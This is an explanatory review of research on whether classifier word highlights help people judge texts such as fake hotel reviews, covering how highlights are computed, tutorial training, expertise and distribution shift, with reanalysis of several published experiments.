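# When highlighted words improve human decisions: the effects of training, task familiarity and distribution shift

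## What are word highlights, and what does it mean for something to change their effect?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, genuine or fake. Software can also work out which words counted most towards the label and mark them in colour. These marks, called highlights, are meant to help a person who must make the same judgement and take responsibility for it, such as a website moderator deciding whether to remove a suspicious review. Experiments have given very mixed results on whether people judge better with highlights than without. Three conditions might explain part of the variation: what the person learned before starting, what they already believe about the task, and whether the text resembles the classifier's training examples.

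Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes by writers who had only imagined their stay. One fake opens "You made **Chicago** a wonderful stay!", goes on "**I** came with *very* little *on* hand", and near the end promises "**I will be back**!" Bold here stands for red, which marked words that point to a fake, and italics for green, which marked words that point to a genuine review. The screen showed ten distinct marked words, seven red (ask, back, be, Chicago, I, my, will) and three green (on, that, very), with darker shades for stronger associations. It is not obvious why "Chicago" should count against a review of a Chicago hotel. According to Lai, Liu and Tan, people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places.

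### How software picks the words

Those colours came from a linear support vector machine, one of the simpler classifiers in use. It ignores word order. Training gives every word in the vocabulary one fixed number, its coefficient, and the classifier adds up the coefficients of the words it finds:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ records whether word j is present, wⱼ is that word's coefficient, and b is a constant. Suppose a positive score means "fake", and a review contains "Chicago", "my" and "on", with invented coefficients of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5. If no other term contributes, the score is 0.8 and the prediction is "fake". The software ranks the words in the review by the absolute size of their coefficients and highlights the top ten. A coefficient is the same in every review, so "Chicago" always pushes the prediction towards "fake", and a person could in principle learn this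 once and apply it to other reviews.

More complex classifiers have no such list of coefficients to read off. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a way round this, which they named LIME. It treats the classifier as a sealed box and probes it around one text:

1. Delete words from the text at random, many times over, to get a large set of thinned copies.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
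3. Give more weight to copies that stay close to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model, limited to K words, to those probabilities.

In symbols, step 4 finds the simple model g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the classifier and π(z) is the closeness weight. The coefficients of g become the highlights. They describe the classifier only near this one text, so a word can be red in one review and green in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten words per text, so they knew which words it should find, and it recovered over 90% of them. They also noted that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text, a faithful linear summary may not exist.

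Neural networks such as BERT, a widely used language model, build a representation of each word by mixing in information from the other words. Attention weights are the proportions of that mix. For their BERT highlights, Lai, Liu and Tan took the weights that the first position in the text gives to each word in the network's last layer, and averaged them over the layer's 12 parallel attention units. The result lies between 0 and 1, so it shows how much weight a word received but not which prediction the word supports.

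Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which track how the output responds to small changes in the input. They also found that very different attention patterns could give equivalent predictions. Others replied that the answer depends on what an explanation is meant to do. In a preliminary look at sample sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with a standard measure of how pairs of words jointly affect the output.

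The words a person sees highlighted depend heavily on the model and the method used to choose them. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) list the top ten words for a single restaurant review under several models and methods. The list from the support vector machine's coefficients and the list from BERT's attention share only the word "quick". The lists from BERT's attention and from LIME applied to BERT also share only one word, "enough". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An experiment on highlights therefore tests the highlights that one method draws from one model, and a disappointing result for highlights based on attention may not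 apply to those based on coefficients.

### Signed highlights, unsigned highlights and predicted labels

A signed highlight uses colour to show which label the word favours, while an unsigned highlight shows only that the word mattered. Coefficients and LIME can produce either kind, but attention can produce only unsigned highlights.

In an earlier hotel-review experiment, Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, marked the top ten words in blue and left out the signs because they could reveal the predicted label. In the Chicago review, for example, seven of the ten marked words are red, so a reader can guess that the classifier's answer is "fake" by counting colours, without understanding any of the words. Lai, Liu and Tan later used signed highlights without a label in one experiment, partly to exclude the effect of predicted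 labels, but by this reasoning they excluded only some of it.

Even a plain blue highlight carries information for a reader who knows how the software chooses what to mark. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) distinguish two idealised readers. The naive reader uses the highlighted features but ignores why the algorithm picked them. The sophisticated reader also draws conclusions from the choice itself, including from what the algorithm left out. Guo and Spiess prove that a highlighting policy optimal for the sophisticated reader can perform arbitrarily badly for the naive one. The theorem does not transfer directly to the text experiments, because its readers see only the highlighted features, while people in the experiments can read the whole review. But it gives a formal reason to expect the same highlights to affect different people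 differently.

Showing people the predicted label is a different treatment from showing them highlights alone, because a person who sees "the machine predicts that this review is fake" can score as well as the machine by copying it. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people without help got 51.1% of reviews right, which is about chance, and the classifier got 87%. Unsigned highlights alone raised people's accuracy only slightly. The predicted label alone raised it to 61.9%, and the label with shaded highlights raised it to 72.5%. The combination therefore improved accuracy by 21.4 points over no help, but the label alone gave 10.8 of those points, so the effect of adding highlights to the label was 10.6 points.

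Some of that remainder may have little to do with which words are highlighted. When Lai and Tan coloured random words next to the machine's label, people agreed with the machine 73.4% of the time, which was more often than with the label alone but less than the 78.7% with the real highlights. Highlights from newer systems may have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), highlights made people about 15 seconds faster at checking language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and more likely to accept those answers.

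### What counts as helping

Accuracy is the share of items a person or model labels correctly. Two comparisons based on it are often confused. The benefit over unaided people is the accuracy of assisted people minus that of unaided people. The gain over the model is the accuracy of assisted people minus that of the model alone on the same items. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) uses this gain as its main measure and calls it "accuracy gain". Assisted people reach complementary performance when they are more accurate than both unaided people and the model alone.

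The made-up counts below show how the first comparison can come out well and the second badly. The task is to give each of 100 reviews one of two labels, and the model labels 85 correctly.

| Correct answers | On the 85 reviews the model gets right | On the 15 it gets wrong | On all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| People with highlights | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| Model alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |

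People shown highlights do 14 points better than unaided people but 11 points worse than the model. This is roughly the usual pattern for AI assistance in general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found it in a meta-analysis of 106 studies, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor, finds it again. On average, combinations of people and AI do better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (1,955 measured effects), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (171 effects). The individual effects vary far more than chance would produce, which is a good reason to ask why assistance works in some settings and fails in others.

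The middle columns of the table show overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong predictions that people agree with. With two labels, agreeing with a wrong prediction means being wrong, so here it is 9 out of 15, or 60%. Underreliance is the share of the model's right predictions that people reject, here 17 out of 85, or 20%. The gain over the model is the 6 errors people catch minus the 17 right predictions they reject, or −11. With a model this accurate, people who reject a fifth of its right predictions would do worse than the model even if they caught all its mistakes.

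Measuring overreliance also requires a baseline. The unaided people in the table still gave the same wrong answer as the model on 8 of the 15 reviews. With the highlights, people made only one more error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) handles this well by separating the items the AI got right from those it got wrong, then comparing assisted with unaided people in each group. Help that exposed people to the model's answers raised their accuracy on the items the AI got right but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong.

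Papers calculate overreliance with different denominators, so their percentages are not always comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in 20 of them people decided first, then saw the AI's advice, then could revise. That design allows a stricter definition of overreliance, which counts only right answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. It excludes mistakes that people would have made alone.

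### When one factor changes the effect of another

A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. To learn whether training moderates the effect of highlights, an experimenter needs four groups of people and one subtraction of subtractions:

(trained with highlights − trained without) − (untrained with highlights − untrained without)

Suppose untrained people score 55% without highlights and 60% with them, while trained people score 62% without and 75% with. Highlights add 5 points for untrained people and 13 for trained people. Training therefore moderates the effect of highlights, in this case by making it 8 points larger.

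If the 75% were 67% instead and the other numbers stayed the same, training would still help by 7 points with or without highlights, and trained people with highlights would still do best. But highlights would add 5 points for both trained and untrained people, so training would not moderate the effect of highlights.

If everybody in an experiment gets highlights, we cannot distinguish these two cases. Trained people would beat untrained people in both, 75% to 60% or 67% to 60%, but that alone doesn't show that training makes highlights more useful. Training can also reduce the highlights' effect. If a tutorial teaches the same patterns that the highlights mark, trained people might score 65% with or without them. Highlights then add 0 points for trained people and 5 for untrained people, so the change in their effect is 0 − 5 = −5 points, even though training itself helps, because it makes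 the highlights redundant.

### Kinds of task and kinds of item

The same subtraction works for the other two conditions, with a different factor in place of training. For prior beliefs, a lot depends on where the correct answers come from. In an emulation task, such as sorting online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, people can supply the answers, and *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) treats their grasp of them as perfect. In a discovery task, such as identifying fake hotel reviews, the answers come from outside events that people predict poorly. Lai, Liu and Tan regard the two as ends of a continuum, since a novice may learn something new from a model that only emulates experts.

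The last condition is whether an item is in-distribution, meaning that it follows the same statistical pattern as the model's training data, or out-of-distribution, meaning that it doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. It was right 94.0% of the time on other posts from the same collection, which are in-distribution, but 57.3% of the time on pages from websites about the same two subjects, which are out-of-distribution. Highlights showed that part of the reason was the classifier's reliance on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but occurred in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group.

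A person who sees "Posting" highlighted as evidence of atheism can tell at once that something is wrong. But if they were equally suspicious of "Chicago" in the hotel review, they would reject a correct prediction.

Changing the items can also change the classifier's accuracy, so a person's performance relative to the classifier can change even when their own accuracy doesn't. Someone who sorts 60% of texts correctly from either source would trail the classifier by 34 points on the newsgroup posts but lead it by almost 3 on the web pages. Liu and colleagues faced such a drop in the model's accuracy when they tested people on short biographies and on criminal defendants younger than any in the training data. Comparing aided with unaided people avoids this problem, provided both groups judge the same kind of item.

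## Does a training session before the task make highlights more useful?

Most of the evidence on whether a tutorial changes how useful highlights are comes from the study that produced the "Chicago" review. In that study, Lai and colleagues trained people on some hotel reviews and tested them on others.

The collection holds 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine posts from TripAdvisor and half fakes by paid writers. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80% of the reviews and tested them on the other 320. The linear support vector machine classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly, and BERT 90.9%. The researchers ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 480 participants, 80 per condition, and every participant judged 20 test reviews for $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer. The researchers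 preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting data.

### What the tutorials contained

One kind of tutorial was a page of guidelines that participants had to keep open for at least 30 seconds. It listed six rules from earlier research on fake reviews. Fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and use more verbs, emotional words, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about space, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location".

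The other kind was a series of ten reviews from the training data. For each one, the participant first guessed whether it was fake. The screen then gave the true answer and the classifier's prediction, marked the top ten words in red and green, and listed which words pointed which way. The classifier happened to be right about all ten, so participants got no practice at catching its mistakes. (*To Err Is AI!* (2024) used the same task, with LIME highlights from BERT, and tried a training session on debugging the model.)

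Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten reviews. The simplest was to pick them at random. The other two start by giving each word j an overall importance:

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in review i, and it counts as zero unless the word is among the ten highlighted there.

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed together with LIME, aims for coverage. It looks for the set S of at most ten reviews that maximises

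Σⱼ Iⱼ · [word j is highlighted in at least one review in S]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so a greedy algorithm picks the review that adds the most, then the review that adds the most to that one, and so on. Its total is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

Spaced repetition borrows from research on learning, where people remember material better if they meet it again after a gap. Lai and colleagues wrote a new objective for it:

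Σⱼ Iⱼ · [the last review highlighting word j comes at least three places after the first]

A word's first appearance now adds nothing, but a later one can add a lot, and the order of the reviews matters. The 63% guarantee no longer applies, because it requires each new review to add less the more reviews there already are.

A toy case with five reviews, A to E, and invented weights shows the difference:

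| Word | Weight | Highlighted in | Sum of weights | Importance I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3 | A, B, C | 9 | 3 |
| my | 2 | A, B | 4 | 2 |
| location | 1 | C | 1 | 1 |
| luxury | 1 | D | 1 | 1 |
| husband | 1 | E | 1 | 1 |

Suppose SP-LIME can pick four reviews. It first picks A, which covers "Chicago" and "my" for a score of 5. Review B would now add nothing, while C, D and E would each add a new word worth 1. SP-LIME picks those three, which brings the score to 8 and covers every word.

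Under spaced repetition, a word counts only if it is highlighted in both the first and last of the four reviews, the only two that are three places apart. The order A, C, D, B scores 5, because A and B share "Chicago" and "my". The four reviews that SP-LIME chose could score at most 3, with A first and C last. The order A, B, C, D scores 0, because "Chicago" last appears only two places after it first appears. A learner trained by spaced repetition therefore sees "my" twice and never sees "husband".

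### Tutorials without highlights

In Experiment 1, all participants judged the test reviews without help. Five groups had each taken a different tutorial beforehand, and a sixth had taken none. The exact percentages come from Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), which reprints the study.

| Tutorial | Accuracy | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
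| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Ten random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| Ten examples chosen by SP-LIME | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Ten examples chosen by spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Tutorials brought people to about 60%, still far below the classifier. Only the guidelines and the random examples were significantly better than no tutorial. The differences between the six groups accounted for 3.3% of the variation in people's scores (η² = 0.033).

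Carefully selecting the examples brought no benefit. Accuracy was highest with random examples, though the tutorials did not differ significantly from each other. Selection may not have mattered because the strongest words, such as "I", "my" and "Chicago", are so common in these reviews that any ten examples will repeat them. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to what worked, since they rated the random examples lowest.

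Before the experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students work through the tutorials while thinking aloud. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven simply memorised words or matched patterns. "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive," one recited. All 12 were confused about why particular words indicated that a review was genuine or deceptive, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Some of these reasons were good. One student worked out without any guidelines that fake reviews offer nothing specific. Another decided that nobody would bother to write more than five lines.

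People still make this complaint about highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), another study of fake reviews, the great majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, and some suggested adding notes to explain why particular words mattered.

Memorising words without understanding them can still work here, because the linear classifier's coefficients are fixed and the test reviews are about the same 20 hotels as the training reviews.

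### Highlights after a tutorial

Perhaps people had learned the patterns but could not recall them all while reading. So in Experiment 2, everyone received the combined tutorial, with guidelines and spaced repetition, but the help available during the task varied.

| Help during the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% |
| Signed highlights and predicted label | 72.3% |
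| The same, with guidelines on request | 70.5% |
| The same, with a statement that the classifier is about 86% accurate | 74.0% |

Signed highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points over trained people without help. Unsigned highlights did not help. Accuracy with them was 2.6 points lower, a difference well within chance (p = 0.67). The effect size for highlights (η² = 0.23) was much larger than for the tutorials. But trained people with signed highlights still scored 15.6 points below the classifier.

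Having the guidelines at hand during the task made no visible difference, although the students in the interviews had asked for exactly that.

Adding the predicted label to signed highlights improved performance by only 1.6 points, which was not significant. Lai and colleagues consider this good news because people can do well with less input from the machine. However, the tutorial's ten examples showed the prediction next to the red and green words, which gave participants practice in guessing the label from the colours. If many learned to do this, showing the label would have added little information, which could explain the small gain. The result would then reflect participants' ability to work out the machine's answer more than their ability to judge reviews.

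Unsigned highlights don't allow this decoding, and they failed, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. People who saw blue marks also had to recall which answer each word supported from a tutorial several minutes earlier. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing coloured words without the surrounding text and testing whether people score just as well.

Lai and colleagues also counted how many individuals beat the classifier on their own 20 reviews. Of the 320 people with signed highlights, 26 (8.1%) did, compared with 2 of the 480 (0.4%) in Experiment 1. They see this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together can outperform AI alone. However, with only 20 reviews each, about 9% of the 320 would outscore the classifier by luck if they all had the same underlying accuracy, about 72%, and their errors were unrelated to the classifier's. So the count gives no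 reason to think that any of these people were really better than the classifier.

### Training when everyone has highlights

Experiment 3 comes closest to testing whether training and highlights work together. Every participant saw one of three kinds of highlights during the task, and half of each group first went through ten examples chosen by spaced repetition. The training did not include the guidelines because they came from research on linear classifiers and would not have suited BERT.

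| Highlights | No training | Training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's coefficients (signed) | 64.1% | 72.8% | 8.7 points |
| BERT with LIME (signed) | 59.2% | 64.9% | 5.7 points |
| BERT attention (unsigned) | 54.1% | 58.2% | 4.1 points |

Training helped overall (η² = 0.049), but the kind of highlight had a larger effect (η² = 0.13). BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier, but its highlights were less useful to people. Among trained participants, 85.0% found the linear classifier's tutorial useful, compared with 57.5% for the tutorial built from BERT's LIME highlights and 47.5% for the one built from its attention highlights.

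The last column is only weak evidence that training helps most when the highlights are good, and Lai and colleagues report no test of this. The published means and effect sizes imply that scores within a condition had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. With 80 people per condition, the gap between 8.7 and 4.1 has a standard error of almost 3 points, so chance could easily produce it. The training also differed between the rows, because each kind of highlight came with its own examples.

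### Piecing together the missing comparison

None of the three experiments had all four groups needed to show whether training makes highlights more useful: trained and untrained people, each with and without highlights. Experiment 1 showed no highlights during the task, everyone in Experiment 2 was trained, and everyone in Experiment 3 saw highlights.

The four groups do exist across the experiments, however, and can be put side by side. The table uses the linear classifier's signed highlights throughout.

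| Training | Without highlights | With highlights | Effect of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% (Experiment 1) | 64.1% (Experiment 3) | 9.5 points |
| Spaced repetition | 57.9% (Experiment 1) | 72.8% (Experiment 3) | 14.9 points |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 60.4% (Experiment 2) | 70.7% (Experiment 2) | 10.3 points |

Highlights add 5.4 points more for people trained with the spaced-repetition tutorial than for untrained people, but only 0.8 points more for people trained with the combined tutorial. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, so the first is about two standard errors from zero and the second is indistinguishable from zero.

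These estimates are rough because participants were randomly assigned to conditions within each experiment but not to the experiments themselves, so participants may have differed between experiments. It is somewhat reassuring that accuracy with the combined tutorial and no highlights was similar in Experiment 1 (59.2%) and Experiment 2 (60.4%). Still, someone could cite the second row to argue for a strong joint effect, or the third to argue against it. It is also odd that the combined tutorial should add less to the benefit of highlights than the examples alone, since it includes the same kind of examples plus the guidelines. Some of the difference between the two estimates is probably noise.

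In the table, signed highlights from the linear classifier helped people by about ten points or more, whether or not they had a tutorial. This supports, with some confidence, the conclusion that people don't need training to benefit from these highlights. It is unclear whether training increases the benefit, since the data are consistent with anything from no increase to an increase of about ten points.

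### A comparison with the earlier experiment

Lai and Tan had used the same reviews a year earlier with only three training reviews, on which participants guessed and then learned the right answers. People who then saw the predicted label and shaded highlights reached 72.5% accuracy, and those who saw the label and a statement of the classifier's accuracy reached 74.6%. After the full tutorial of 2020, the corresponding figures were 72.3% and 74.0%, with signed highlights in both cases.

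The longer tutorial does not appear to have helped people who could see the predicted label. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the best accuracy did not improve, but they see value in the tutorials because people could now do about as well with signed highlights and no label. The earlier experiment can't confirm that the tutorial caused this, because it had no group with signed highlights alone. In Experiment 3, untrained people with signed highlights reached 64.1% accuracy, which suggests that the tutorial contributed part of the improvement and the colours the rest.

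Small differences between the two studies mean little, because the later study paid more, had stricter attention checks and used different participants. For example, unaided people scored 51.1% in 2019 after three examples and 54.6% in 2020 after none, which doesn't show that the examples made people worse.

Unsigned highlights helped slightly in 2019, but Lai and Tan suspected that they might not have helped at all without the training examples. One of the three training reviews was a fake with many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in the test reviews. If Lai and Tan were right, more training should make unsigned highlights more useful. But in Experiment 2, unsigned highlights brought no benefit, even after a much longer tutorial. The tutorial may have already taught people to look for "my", which would make the highlights redundant.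 Or people may have been unsure what to do with blue highlights after seeing red and green ones in the tutorial. The results of the two studies don't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither study included a group that had unsigned highlights and no examples from the linear classifier.

### An experiment that crosses a tutorial with highlights

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) did run all four groups, but with a different task and a different kind of tutorial. Participants read a short paragraph and answered a multiple-choice question about its logic. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions.

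Half the participants also saw highlights. These marked stretches of text, which the researchers call logic units, instead of single words. The model links these units by their causal relations, and the software highlighted the five that received the most attention from the others. The highlights were therefore unsigned. Because no group saw highlights without the AI's answer, the experiment measures only what highlights add to that advice.

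Participants took the tutorial between two batches of six questions. It had four more questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. Participants who answered a question incorrectly got the right answer and a handwritten explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The tutorial was meant to correct people's opinion of their own ability and did not teach them how to interpret the highlights. The groups without a tutorial answered the same four questions without feedback.

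He and colleagues analyzed data from 249 participants after excluding 65 who failed attention checks. The group with neither tutorial nor highlights had 63 people, and the other three groups had 62 each. On the second batch of questions, neither the tutorial (p = 0.122) nor the highlights (p = 0.148) significantly affected accuracy, and the tutorial did not significantly change the effect of the highlights (p = 0.824). Five measures of how people used the AI's advice also showed no significant effects. Across both batches, people averaged 56.9% accuracy, about ten percentage points below the AI. Of those who saw the highlights, 28.3% found them helpful or very helpful, while most called them slightly or very slightly helpful.

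This is the right design for the question, but it could only have detected a very large effect. Six questions per person give noisy scores, and the researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, which here means that the tutorial changed the effect of the highlights by about 20 points. The study would most likely have missed a change of 5 points, like the larger estimate from the hotel reviews. The tutorial also didn't cover highlights, so there was less reason to expect it to make them more useful.

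### Why the tutorial seemed to help some people and hurt others

After the first batch, He and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many of the six questions they had got right. Of those who then had the tutorial, 50 had guessed too high and 37 too low. The tutorial reduced the average error in their estimates from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but its apparent effect on their answers depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves.

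| Measure, before and after the tutorial | Overrated themselves | Underrated themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

The declines among people who underrated themselves were all statistically significant. The improvements among those who overrated themselves did not meet the strict threshold of 0.0125, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

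He and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People who had overestimated themselves discovered their mistakes and became more willing to accept good advice. People who had underestimated themselves discovered that they were better than they had believed and that the AI made errors. They may have become overconfident or lost faith in the AI (algorithm aversion). These opposite changes would cancel out in the average, which could be why the tutorial had no overall effect.

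The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the numbers. If people who had underrated themselves lost faith in the AI, they should have kept their own answers more often, including the right ones. Instead, the share of right answers they kept fell from 72% to 30%. People who had overrated themselves should have given up more of their right answers when the AI disagreed if they had become humbler, but they gave up fewer.

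Regression to the mean accounts for both patterns. People who happen to do well on six questions are more likely to have underestimated their score, and those who happen to do badly are more likely to have overestimated it. On the next six questions, both groups will tend to move towards the average of about 57% even if the tutorial does nothing. The table can't rule this out, because it compares each group only with its own earlier score. The people without a tutorial would provide a baseline. If the scores of those who underrated themselves fell just as far without feedback, the tutorial did them no harm.

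The researchers also found that people's accuracy improved most where their self-assessment became less inflated, with a correlation of −0.77 among those who had overrated themselves. Part of this correlation follows from how they define self-assessment, which is the estimated score minus the actual score. If the actual score rises and the estimate doesn't change, self-assessment falls automatically.

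A tutorial might harm people who underrate themselves. This experiment doesn't establish that it does, but designers would do well to check.

### Highlights from newer models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have crossed a tutorial about the task with highlights from a newer language model. Recent studies address different but related questions.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) included a different kind of tutorial on highlights, which gave participants practice with the interface. Participants saw passages from history and computer science textbooks in which the system had marked its top five words. Some were asked to correct these words, and the tutorial taught them how and tested them at the end. They hardly needed training in the task itself, since most people can tell a history textbook from one on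 computer science.

Improving a model doesn't necessarily make its highlights more useful. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students correctly, with help from versions of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained for the task. The AI explained its answers either by highlighting the text or by writing out its reasoning. Neither kind of explanation significantly affected performance, and both slowed people down. Written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but highlights did not.

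Language models could also write the tutorials and supply the reasons that the students in the interviews had missed. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) used language models to explain a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits, in plain language for people without a technical background. It concluded that these explanations are not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

Another approach is to give guidance during the task, so people don't have to remember a tutorial. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes hints for people who must tell human from AI-written text. Each hint begins with "Look for" and names a feature of the passage at hand, so it works like a single guideline. Unlike signed highlights, the hints are designed to avoid stating the AI's answer, because people who know it may drift towards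 it.

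## Do experts use highlights better than novices?

Experts may have had years of practice, compared with the few minutes a tutorial gives. If knowing more makes highlights more useful, experts should gain the most from them. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because "expert" can mean at least three things.

Skill at the task is how often a person gets the right answer without help. Knowledge of the subject is related but separate. An intensive-care nurse knows a great deal about severe illness but may never have tried to predict from an admission note whether a patient will die. Experience with AI tools requires neither, and it may affect how much people trust a machine's advice on any subject. A person's knowledge can also vary within a single product. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, built an assistant for users of a data-management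 platform and rated each user's expertise separately for each domain, because someone can easily be an expert in one and a novice in another.

### A trivia game with a computer teammate

The most detailed comparison of skilled and unskilled people uses Quizbowl, a trivia game that thousands of students play. Each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first, and a player can buzz in at any point. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so good players answer early but not recklessly.

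Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave each player a computer teammate. As the question unfolded, the program searched Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions for the closest match and took its answer from there, updating every four words. The human decided when to buzz and what to answer, with up to three kinds of help:

- Guesses were the program's top ten answers, each with a score.
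- Evidence was a set of snippets from the texts that best supported the top guess.
- Highlights marked the words in the question that had also counted most in those texts. If the evidence was visible too, the same words lit up in both places.

Each kind of help could be on or off, which makes eight combinations, including no help. The software picked a combination at random for each player and question, favouring those the player had seen least.

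The researchers recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts through an online forum and hired 40 novices through Mechanical Turk. The study used 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had never seen. Experts could answer as many as they liked, with prizes for finishing the set, while novices had to answer at least 20 and end with a positive score. After dropping people who answered very few questions, the researchers analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

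Some players are better than others and some questions are harder, so Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to separate these influences from the effect of the help. For each answer, the model predicts the chance of being correct from a sum:

baseline + combination of help + player + question + buzzing position

Each player, question and combination of kinds of help has its own coefficient. For experts, the sum also includes terms for the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one. A positive coefficient for highlights means players were more likely to be right with highlights than the other terms would predict. To see whether two kinds of help worked better together, the researchers subtracted the coefficient for each kind from the coefficient for the pair.

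Highlights were the most useful single kind of help for experts, and evidence was the most useful for novices, although both groups benefited from both. Experts gained more from seeing highlights and evidence together than the sum of their separate effects. Novices did not, and they gained less from guesses and evidence together than the sum of those two effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that novices had too much to take in.

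The help also affected how early people buzzed. Unaided novices buzzed much later than experts. With help, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were less accurate. Highlights sped up both groups the most. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

Experts judged the help well on some questions but not on others. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts with evidence answered correctly before half the question had appeared, and nobody without evidence answered correctly before 72% had appeared. But on a question about Copernicus, three experts saw strong evidence for the computer's correct guess and still gave other answers. The snippet said that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", and the researchers think the word "not" may have led the experts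 to reject the guess.

### What the Quizbowl regression can show

The regression is most convincing when it compares kinds of help within one group. The same people played with and without highlights, which were assigned to questions at random, so differences in skill between players can't explain the result. However, the regression estimates the effect of showing highlights, whether or not players used them. Feng and Boyd-Graber note that they would have needed an eye tracker to know what players looked at.

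The novice estimates rest on little data. The model has 199 coefficients (30 for players, 160 for questions, eight for combinations and one for the buzzing position), with only about three novice answers per coefficient. Seven of the experts answered all 160 questions, and together they supplied more than half of the expert answers.

Including the buzzing position also changes what the coefficients mean. If highlights lead people to answer earlier, with fewer clues, their overall accuracy might stay the same or even fall. The regression would still show an improvement from highlights, because these people did better than others who buzzed equally early. That is a reasonable measure of success in Quizbowl, but the hotel-review experiments measured the increase in overall accuracy.

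Comparing experts with novices is even harder, because experts competed against each other and novices played alone. Only experts risked losing a question to an opponent by waiting for another clue. The two extra terms for experts adjust for how intense the competition was on each question, but they can't show how novices would have played against opponents.

This difference could have produced both of the main results. Evidence sat below the question, so reading it meant looking away from the question, which was a bigger disadvantage for experts in a race than for novices playing alone. That alone might make highlights the better choice for experts and evidence the better choice for novices. Novices may also have buzzed early to finish sooner, rather than because they trusted the computer. They were paid to play about 20 questions and needed to get only just over a third right to end with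 a positive score.

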